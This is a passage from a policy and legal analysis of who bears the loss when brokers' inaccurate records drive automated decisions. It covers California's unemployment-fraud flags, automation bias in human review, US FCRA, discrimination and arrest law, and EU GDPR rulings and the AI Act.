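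According to EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), the software raises alerts about unusual behaviour or circumstances. It then gives each person a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the number and seriousness of alerts for that person or others in the household. The California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* lists signs the software looks for, including claimants who share a home or email address and claims in the names of dead people. A shared address could indicate a fraud ring, but unemployed housemates would also share one.

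The software flagged 1.1 million claims as potentially fraudulent, and EDD stopped paying all of them without warning. To restart their payments, claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me, a company that checks documents and selfies. The California Legislative Analyst's Office reports that 600,000 of the claims were legitimate, and that those people went several weeks without benefits. The average benefit was about $330 a week. If all 600,000 were drawing that much, each week of the freeze kept nearly $200 million from them.

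EPIC's complaint gives the same figures, but EPIC took them from an earlier report by the same office, so the complaint is not independent confirmation. EPIC also cites them as showing that the tool was 46% accurate, but 46% is the share of flagged claims that might have been fraudulent, not the share of all claims the tool judged correctly. The true share of correct flags could be lower, because nobody established that the other 500,000 claims were fraudulent.

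EDD's February 2021 breakdown, reported in Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, shows how uncertain those cases were. By then 409,000 people had verified their identities and EDD had classed 67,000 claims as known or suspected fraud. About 454,000 people had never opened the email asking them to verify. Some were presumably criminals using stolen names, but others may have found work or used up their benefits, and so had no reason to reply. The Legislative Analyst's Office criticised EDD's estimate of fraud in the state's regular programme because EDD had counted claimants as fraudsters if they did not confirm their identity.

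The error rate also depends on which claims are counted. The Thomson Reuters screen flagged 3.5 million claims as suspicious, and EDD had already disqualified about 1.9 million of them, according to TPG Online Daily, a Californian news site. The error rate among all 3.5 million could therefore be lower than the rate among the frozen claims, or it could be higher, since EDD was disqualifying many eligible people at the time.

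Thomson Reuters does not appear to have responded publicly to the 600,000 figure or to EPIC's complaint. Its general position, in Thomson Reuters (2021), is that the product gives agencies guidance about risk and the agencies then decide how to act. This is partly right, since EDD chose to stop the payments. The company also says on its *Fraud detection software* page that customers may not use the data as a factor in deciding eligibility for government benefits. But it was selling the product to benefits agencies as a way to stop fraud before they paid out, so it should have expected that an agency might stop payments.

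The company also said it had helped California identify and prevent up to $60 billion in fraudulent claims. EDD later credited the tool with about $10.5 billion over 2020 and 2021. The larger figure may also cover the state's other anti-fraud measures.

EDD had an emergency. Its director, Nancy Farias, told legislators that the state had stopped $120 billion in attempted fraud over two years but had lost $20 billion, according to KPBS's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny* (2022). The losses included $810 million paid in the names of about 45,000 prisoners. Farias argued that people were still underestimating identity theft. The Legislative Analyst's Office replied that nearly all the fraud had targeted a temporary federal programme that had few safeguards and had since ended.

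EDD could not have known how reliable the flags were, because it did not measure how well any of its anti-fraud tools detected fraud (California State Auditor, 2021). If EDD could have reached the claimants, checking a random sample of 400 flagged claims before the freeze would have shown that about half were legitimate, give or take five percentage points.

The department has since compared the tool's flags with its final decisions on claims, but it has not published the error rates, and some of the vendor's information is still proprietary. If those final decisions treat people who never replied as fraudsters, the comparison will make the tool look better than it is. EDD adjusted the rules in January 2022 to flag fewer legitimate claimants, and its *Fraud Tools Assessment* (2023) describes regular checks of the rules against fraud and non-fraud findings.

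In November 2023 the US Labor Department told states to document and investigate automated flags and to analyse their data on how the system is working, according to a letter quoted in MuckRock's *Benefits fraud detection system studies*.

### Notice before action

The Legislative Analyst's Office argues that EDD should have warned people and given them 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped their payments. The threshold formula supports requiring less evidence to ask for identification than to stop payment. If wrongly withholding a week's benefit is as bad as wrongly paying one, the threshold for stopping payment is 50%, and at most 45% of the flags were right. Asking for identification does much less harm. If it takes $30 worth of an honest claimant's time and could save the state a month of fraudulent payments, about $1,400, the threshold is only 2%.

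Giving notice would have been expensive, though. If all the other 500,000 claims had been fraudulent and each had drawn the average benefit for 30 more days, the state would have lost about $700 million. Honest claimants could recover the withheld money once they had verified their identities, but people who have lost their jobs may not be able to wait for it. When EDD froze accounts earlier in 2020, an advocate quoted by Council (2020) warned that even a few days without funds could bring fees and overdraft charges.

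EDD could have reduced both harms by stopping payment at once where another record directly contradicted the claim, for example by showing that the claimant was in prison, and giving notice to people flagged on weaker grounds. A shorter deadline would also have limited the losses, but only if EDD could handle the replies. Earlier in the pandemic, each of its field offices had about 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers reached a member of staff. Under those conditions, a missed deadline is very weak evidence that a claim is fraudulent.

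The other objection to notice is that it tips people off. This objection is decisive for an arrest, since a suspect who gets a letter may leave, and serious for a fraud inquiry that depends on watching an account. It is weak for most decisions about jobs, housing and credit, where the applicant already knows that someone is checking and cannot change a court file. US law requires notice in some of these cases. A useful notice would include the record and its source, because an applicant told only that "a report" was unfavourable cannot point out that an eviction in it was somebody else's.

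*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the official using the system and too little on whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. When records are wrong, this matters practically as well as morally, because the applicant often knows at once that a record is false, while an official may need hours to find out.

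### Human review

Many organisations rely on an employee to review a flag before acting on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. Reviewing California's 1.1 million flags at ten minutes each would have taken about 100 people a full year.

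Reviewers may also defer to the system, which researchers call automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made an identification and then saw advice labelled as coming from an AI system or another source. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. These rates are fairly low, but participants had given an answer before they saw the advice, unlike an employee who opens a file already marked "high risk". The experiment also did not test whether people overlook problems that the system fails to mention.

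The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. Checking a conviction against a court file takes far more work than clicking "approve", so reviewers may skip it.

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also did, and they found much weaker effects. Online workers paid by the task have a reason to hurry, so their results may overstate how often a trained investigator would defer to the AI, though investigators with daily quotas also have a reason to hurry.

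*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendation 70% of the time, and others in which they frequently overrode such tools. Following a recommendation does not prove deference, since a judge may have reached the same view anyway. In one study, some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked. A reviewer who sees only the broker's record and the score has no additional information to use.

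Giving the reviewer an explanation does not reliably help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI model's advice. Adding analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigated possible fraud and explained why it departed from another model's prediction. The agent's coherent explanations inspired confidence, but they did not show that its judgment was any better.

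A deployer can make review more useful by having reviewers look up the original source and write down their own view before they see the score. It can then test the reviewers by mixing records it knows to be false into their normal work. Suppose they approve 60 of every 100 such records. If a quarter of the system's flags were wrong, and reviewers approved those at the same rate and rejected none of the correct ones, about a sixth of the flags they approved would still be wrong.

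## Who is liable under United States law

No set of checks catches every wrong record, so some people will still lose a job or a flat, or be held overnight, because of an error. Whether they can recover anything under US law depends on whom they sue and, above all, on the purpose for which the broker sold the data.

| Possible defendant | What it owes the person | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Original source, such as a bank | To investigate a dispute that a credit bureau passes on | Does not cover every source, such as a court |
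| Broker | Careful procedures, a copy of the file, and an investigation of disputes | Only if it sells consumer reports |
| AI vendor | The broker's duties, if its scores are consumer reports; not to discriminate, if it acts as the employer's agent | Courts have not settled either point |
| Deployer | Notice that a report led to a refusal; not to discriminate | No general duty to check the report |
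| Government buyer | Lawful grounds for an arrest; fair records under the Privacy Act | Immunities and exemptions |

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

The FCRA applies to "consumer reports", which include much more than credit reports. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which began a 2026 lawsuit over AI hiring scores, sets out the Act's definitions. Data form a consumer report if they meet three conditions:

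1. They come from a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people, for a fee, in order to supply such reports to others.
2. They bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life.
3. They help someone decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things, such as a tenancy, or somebody collected them or expected buyers to use them for that.

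The second condition excludes very little, so most disputes are about the other two. An income estimate can be a consumer report when a lender buys it to decide whether to make a loan, but not when a shop buys it to choose who gets a catalogue.

If the data qualify, the Act has rules for each stage of the decision. An employer who wants a background check must first tell the applicant in a separate document and get the applicant's permission. The employer must also certify to the agency that it is following the Act's rules.

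The agency must use reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", but it does not have to guarantee accuracy. An agency that matched an applicant carefully and copied a court file correctly has probably met this duty, even if the court file was wrong. So a false charge like those in the New Jersey audit does not by itself give someone a valid claim. The Act also bars agencies from reporting most unfavourable items other than convictions after seven years, which would normally keep a 2009 eviction out of a tenant's report today.

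Before refusing the applicant because of the report, the employer must give the applicant a copy of it and a summary of their rights. If the employer still wants to refuse after a reasonable wait, it must send a second notice, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains. Lenders and landlords only have to give notice after they refuse, when a landlord may already have let the flat to someone else.

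The applicant can ask the agency for the file, including its sources, and dispute anything in it. The agency then has to investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete what it can't verify. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit reports showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited back the fees and interest. A federal court in Illinois let her sue three agencies for failing to investigate properly.

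A bank that supplied the record must also investigate once an agency passes on the dispute. In *Panchenko v. Comenity Capital Bank*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a man claimed that an identity thief had run up a card debt in his name, which the bank reported to all three big credit bureaus. He disputed the debt without success, then sued. People cannot sue a bank under the Act merely for reporting a false debt. They must first dispute it through an agency, so someone who doesn't know about the record has no claim against the bank yet.

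If an agency was negligent, the applicant can recover the losses they can prove, such as two months' wages. If the violation was wilful, they can instead recover between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, and a jury can add punitive damages. After *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a person whose report is false can usually claim damages in federal court only if a business received the report.

A reckless violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act counts as wilful, but the Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company is not reckless if it followed a reasonable, though mistaken, reading of the Act. This protects companies whose products raise new legal questions, as AI hiring scores do.

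### Where the Act stops

Brokers try to keep data outside the Act by forbidding customers to use it for the decisions the Act covers, as Thomson Reuters does with its fraud product. A customer who ignores this term breaks the contract, but the person harmed by the decision is not a party to the contract and may never learn of it.

A disclaimer does not protect a broker that expects customers to ignore it. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Filiquarian, which sold criminal record searches through mobile apps. The company stated in a disclaimer that the searches were not for screening employees, but its advertisements suggested that use. Liability is less clear when a broker never advertises the forbidden use but makes little effort to find out what its customers do.

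The Act places lighter duties on deployers. An employer must give an applicant time to respond, but does not have to look up the court file or wait for the agency to finish investigating. An employer who sends both notices on time and then rejects an applicant because of another person's conviction has probably complied. If the data came from a marketing broker and is not a consumer report, the employer does not have to send those notices either.

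Ordinary negligence law may not fill the gap. Maatman, Riley and McCormack (2023), in *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*, describe a lawsuit over wrong credit scores. The judge let the FCRA claim continue but struck the negligence claim because the plaintiffs could not show that Equifax owed them a duty of care. Other courts need not follow that ruling, but anyone suing an unregulated broker for carelessness would face the same objection and would have no FCRA claim. The judge also struck the request for an injunction under the FCRA. If other courts agree, people may be able to win money from an agency but not an order to fix its matching software.

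A federal rule that would have brought more brokers under the Act never took effect, because the regulator withdrew it.

### Whether the 2021 opinion on name matching still stands

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the FCRA, issued an advisory opinion on the practice behind TransUnion's terrorist alerts. The opinion, *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), stated that a consumer reporting agency that matches records to people by name alone is not using reasonable procedures.

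The CFPB withdrew the opinion and 66 other documents on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal was not necessarily final, but the CFPB does not appear to have restored the opinion since.

Withdrawing the opinion did not make name-only matching lawful, because the duty it interpreted is still in the Act. An appeals court had already condemned TransUnion's failure to compare birth dates in Sandra Cortez's case. NCLC (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

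The withdrawal matters more for enforcement. According to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, the CFPB has also dismissed most of its enforcement actions since early 2025, which leaves more enforcement to private lawsuits. In those lawsuits, a company can more easily argue that its reading of the Act was reasonable if no official guidance contradicts it. That argument should fail for name-only matching because of the Cortez ruling, but it could succeed on questions that no appeals court has decided.

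### Is an AI score a consumer report?

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* raises one of those questions. Eightfold sells software that scores job applicants from 0 to 5 for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in a California court on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

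Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through web pages with Eightfold's name in the address, and did not get an interview. The complaint argues:

1. Eightfold gathers information on applicants from outside their applications, including from LinkedIn and GitHub.
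2. It combines this with the application and the employer's data to produce a score, so it assembles and evaluates information on people.
3. The score and the profile behind it describe applicants' personal characteristics.
4. Employers pay for the scores and use them to decide whom to consider.
5. Eightfold is therefore a consumer reporting agency, and its scores are consumer reports.
6. Eightfold did not get the required certifications from employers, and applicants could not see or correct their reports, so it broke the law.

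The fourth premise should be easy to prove if, as the complaint alleges, employers often discard low-ranked applications before anyone reads them. The third is also fairly strong. The complaint quotes Eightfold's privacy policy as covering inferences about attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes, and Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports the allegation that Eightfold labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert". Eightfold describes the score as a match between a candidate and a particular job, not a rating of the candidate, but a report that someone is a poor match still bears on whether they get the job.

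Eightfold disputes the first premise, saying that it uses what applicants choose to submit and data its customers have authorised, and that candidates can view and correct errors, according to HR Brew's *AI powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026). The complaint quotes marketing material in which Eightfold says it analyses public sources such as job boards and CV databases. Both statements could be true if Eightfold trained its model on public data about other people and then scored Kistler using only her own application. Her lawyers allege "upon information and belief" that it also collected her social media profiles and location data, which means they are inferring this. Kistler has never seen her profile, so she cannot identify a false entry in it.

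Eightfold's motion to dismiss challenges the second premise. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company argued in April 2026 that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use. On this view, the employer is evaluating its own applicants, and no outside agency is reporting on them.

Polenberg (2026) takes a similar position in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, arguing that a company that sells database software does not become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it. He says courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to whom, and who controlled the system.

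The answers to these questions may not favour Eightfold. A database returns what the customer put in, whereas Eightfold allegedly adds information of its own and applies a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs. The complaint also alleges that the company keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate them for other jobs. If that is right, Eightfold is doing more than running a tool for one employer.

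ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) also predicts that the source of the data will matter, and suggests that a court could treat the software as an employer's internal scoring tool if most of the data came from that employer. National Law Review raises another possible defence, an exemption for information solely about dealings between the person and whoever makes the report. That exemption would be a poor fit for a profile drawn from LinkedIn.

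The complaint relies on a 2024 CFPB circular, which stated that a developer could be assembling or evaluating information if it used data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. But the CFPB had withdrawn the circular too (ClearStar, *CFPB Withdraws Several Guidance Documents for FCRA and Consumer Reporting Agencies*), eight months before Kistler sued. A court can still find the circular's reasoning persuasive.

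The case has moved to a federal court in northern California, which appears not to have ruled on the motion. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the question as open on 1 October. If the plaintiffs win on the definition, Eightfold could still argue under *Safeco* that its reading was reasonable, and so avoid the $100 to $1,000 per violation. California's law on such reports sets a minimum award of $10,000, except in class actions.

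A win would matter more for future applicants, because vendors of similar scores would need procedures for keeping them accurate and handling disputes. Employers would also have to show applicants their scores before rejecting them on that basis.

### When an AI vendor acts for the employer

*Mobley v. Workday* tests another way to hold a vendor liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software since 2017 and been rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection within an hour. He sued Workday in 2023 for race, age and disability discrimination.

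Federal law bans discrimination by employers and their agents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But she held that it could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Workday's website had advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

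At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this would not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent. She also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same work.

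In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The main ruling since then came on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report these decisions:

- California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.
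- Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers are liable.
- One plaintiff can pursue a claim that the software screens out people by using signs of illness, such as medical leave.
- Another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans fails because she had not asked permission to add it.

In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

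These rulings decided whether the claims could go ahead if the allegations were true. None found that Workday discriminated. Workday told Reuters that its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). Proving otherwise may be difficult because a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that lawyer-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*).

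Discrimination law helps only some people harmed by inaccurate data. It does not require records to be accurate, so an applicant whose record shows a stranger's conviction because of a random matching error has no claim under it. The law could help if the errors fall mainly on one group. For example, an employer that rejected everyone Experian could not find would turn away Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and might face a claim even if it never considered ethnicity.

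The defences in *Kistler* and *Mobley* also conflict. To avoid the FCRA, a vendor would argue that its software is part of the employer's own hiring process. The more fully it shows this, the more it looks like the employer's agent, which makes it easier to sue for discrimination.

### When the state is the buyer

The FCRA's notice rules cover decisions about credit, insurance or a job, so they do not help someone arrested because of a broker's record. Two Supreme Court cases deal with arrests based on database errors, but in both cases the errors were in the government's own records.

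In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), police in Phoenix stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street. They arrested him because their computer still showed a warrant that a court had cancelled 17 days earlier, and they found marijuana. Courts sometimes exclude evidence from an unlawful arrest to deter police misconduct. The Supreme Court held that this purpose did not justify excluding the marijuana, because court staff had apparently made the mistake and excluding the evidence would not make them more careful.

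*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this to a mistake by the police themselves. An Alabama officer arrested Bennie Herring after a neighbouring county's sheriff's office reported an active warrant, and found drugs and a pistol. The sheriff's office discovered within minutes that the warrant had been withdrawn five months earlier, but by then the officer had searched him. The Court allowed the evidence, by five votes to four, because the error was isolated and merely negligent. It would have excluded evidence if the police had been reckless in keeping their records or had knowingly made false entries.

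An isolated broker error is unlikely to keep evidence out of court, because a broker is even further removed from the arresting officer than a court clerk is, but a pattern of errors might. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in *Evans* that police could not reasonably rely on a records system that routinely led to false arrests and had no way of staying accurate. The Oregon officers' testimony that ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate" could support such an argument. But immigration courts seldom exclude evidence from unlawful arrests.

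These rulings do not help an innocent person, who has no evidence to exclude and wants compensation. State and local officers have qualified immunity unless they violated a clearly established right, and an officer who reasonably trusted a database entry will usually be protected. Suing federal officers directly under the Constitution has become almost impossible since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022).

The person can instead sue the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which has many exceptions. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), an FBI team broke into the wrong family's home in Atlanta after an agent relied on a GPS device. The Supreme Court revived the family's lawsuit but left a lower court to decide whether an exception for officials' discretionary choices blocked it. The Act also excludes mistakes by independent contractors, and the companies ICE pays to verify addresses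 could fall into that category.

The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to a general duty to check government data. A federal agency that uses its records to make a determination about someone must keep them accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair. Four limits make this much less useful for purchased data:

- The duty covers records an agency keeps and retrieves by a person's name or another identifier. An officer who looks someone up in a broker's own database may leave no such record, though addresses that ICE loads into its own system could qualify.
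- Law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their files from the accuracy duty.
- The Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, and so excludes many of the people ICE looks for.
- To win damages, a person must prove that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully and that they lost money as a result.

The government has less protection when it supplies a false record. In *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a man to sue a federal lender under the FCRA for telling a credit bureau that he was behind on a loan he had repaid.

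### Who bears the loss

The table shows where the loss is likely to fall in four cases, before any claims between companies under their contracts.

| Case | Job, loan or tenancy, using a consumer report | The same decision, using data outside the FCRA | Arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong record:** a court file lists a dropped charge as a conviction | The person, if the broker copied it with reasonable care; the broker, if it then fails to investigate a dispute properly | Usually the person | Usually the person, if officers reasonably trusted the file |
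| **Wrong match:** a stranger's conviction appears in the person's file | The broker, if it matched carelessly, for example by name alone | Usually the person | The person, unless the officers' mistake was unreasonable and no immunity applies |
| **Tampered record:** a bribed employee adds a debt or a conviction | The broker, if its controls were unreasonable; otherwise the person, unless the culprit can pay | The person, unless the culprit can pay | The person, unless officers knew of the false entry or were responsible for it |
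| **True but irrelevant record:** an old eviction, or a van registered to someone other than its driver | The person, unless the record was too old to report or its use was discriminatory | The person, unless its use was discriminatory | Often the person; a court may order officers to change their practice, but damages are harder to win |

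## Who is liable under European and British law

Unlike American law, European law puts much the same duties on the buyer of personal data as on the broker. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a "controller" and owes duties to the people the data describes. A broker that sells tenant records and a letting agent that buys them to choose a tenant are both controllers, even if the records are labelled "for marketing only".

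Suppose a broker's file shows that a court evicted an applicant in 2023 for unpaid rent, but the record belongs to somebody else with the same name. The broker gives the applicant a score of 31 out of 100, and the agent's software refuses everyone below 40.

### What the GDPR requires of the broker and the agent

Under Article 5, personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and must be able to show that they did. Whether data is accurate depends on what the controller uses it for. The EU's highest court does not appear to have settled how far a buyer must check a purchased record. Still, an agent who never compared birth dates would struggle to show that they had taken every reasonable step.

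A controller that gets personal data from somebody else must normally tell the person it describes, within a month at most, what kind of data it holds and where the data came from (Article 14). This would tell the applicant which broker to contact, though possibly too late to get the flat. Some cases are exempt, such as when telling people would take disproportionate effort. A broker that merged several sources and can't tell which one supplied the eviction record may give only general information about its sources, so poor provenance records also weaken this right.

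The applicant can demand a correction, and the controller must usually respond within a month. An applicant who disputes the record's accuracy can also require the controller to stop using the record while checking it. A broker that corrects the record must tell everyone it sent the record to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The score is harder to dispute directly because it is a prediction, but correcting the eviction record should change it.

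Some American data broker products would be illegal in Europe even if every record were accurate, because Article 10 of the GDPR allows only a public authority to control a comprehensive register of criminal convictions.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A controller may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If a decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

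A broker could argue that it only supplies a score and that its customer makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took this position after a bank refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ. The bank had relied on SCHUFA's score, as TLT's *SCHUFA case* explains. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her information about her data and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

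In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against SCHUFA's position. It reasoned as follows:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include calculating a score.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant.
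4. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would lose protection. The bank would have to explain a score it had not calculated, while SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score, would not have to explain it.
5. The score is therefore an automated decision by SCHUFA if the customer "draws strongly" on it.

The fourth step is the most persuasive, because without it a company could avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from someone else. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty now falls on the agency as well as the lender. The plaintiffs in the American case against Eightfold want a similar result for hiring scores.

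The ruling leaves open how heavily a customer must rely on a score. An agent whose software refuses everyone who scores below 40 clearly draws strongly on the score, but an agent who reads each file and often accepts people below 40 probably does not. The broker's duties therefore depend on how its customers use its scores, and it may have to ask them. The ruling also concerned a score, so if the broker had sent only the eviction record and the agent's software had issued a refusal based on it, the agent would be making the automated decision.

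### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what explanation the person gets

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. An Austrian court found that it had not explained enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to make it say more. CK challenged this, and the case reached the Court of Justice.

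The Court held that people are entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a long description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that telling someone how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

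This could be very useful to someone with a wrong record. If the broker told the refused tenant that they would have scored 74 without the 2023 eviction, the tenant would know which record to dispute. An explanation that mentioned only "payment history" would help much less.

A company that claims trade secrecy must still give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. This gives the person a better chance of access than if the company could simply refuse, though the process could be slow.

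### The AI Act and its delays

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for organisations that develop AI systems ("providers") and those that use them ("deployers"). Most of its duties about data apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in assessing creditworthiness.

Providers of such systems must use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, also requires them to take account of where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected when managing it. This should give AI developers a reason to ask brokers for better records of the data's origin. But these duties cover the data used to build and test a system, not the record the system later reads about an applicant.

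The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers to make sure that input data, to the extent that they control it, is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. It does not mention accuracy. A stranger's eviction would be irrelevant to this applicant, so a court might find a breach, but "representative" describes datasets and makes little sense for a single record. An agent who types in a name and gets back a score based on the vendor's own data could also argue that they control only the name. Deployers must at least tell people that they are using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them.

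Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late.

| Rule | Who must follow it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on some predictions of crime (Article 5) | Providers and deployers | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Quality of training and testing data (Article 10) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; originally 2 August 2026 |
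| Relevance of input data (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same |

High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028 to comply. A vendor that lawfully launches a screening product before December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the product more accurate.

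Whether tenant screening counts as high-risk depends on what the system assesses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a credit agency's scoring system as high-risk if others use the scores to decide who gets housing. They define creditworthiness as the ability and willingness to pay, so a score based on unpaid rent should count as high-risk, but a system that only looked for noise complaints might not.

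Under the Commission's May 2026 draft, a system that looks for fraud in credit applications generally falls outside the high-risk credit category, but one that flags benefit claims for investigation is high-risk because a flag can delay or stop payments. The software that California used on unemployment claims would probably be high-risk in Europe. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version of the draft.

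### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

The ban that already applies covers AI systems that assess someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's *Recital 42* bases the ban on the principle that people should be judged on what they have actually done. It lists characteristics that are not enough on their own for such an assessment, including where people live, how much they owe and what type of car they drive, all of which data brokers sell.

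The word "solely" limits the ban a good deal. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. They could not use a broker's profile alone to predict that someone will commit burglary, but they might be able to use it alongside a fingerprint from a burgled house. The ban would not then help a suspect whose profile was wrong. The ban can also apply to private companies in some cases, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* examines.

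Police work otherwise falls under a data protection directive, not the GDPR. The directive requires police to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible and to take reasonable steps not to pass on inaccurate or outdated data.

### Can bad data make software defective?

A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) extends this right to software, including AI systems. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

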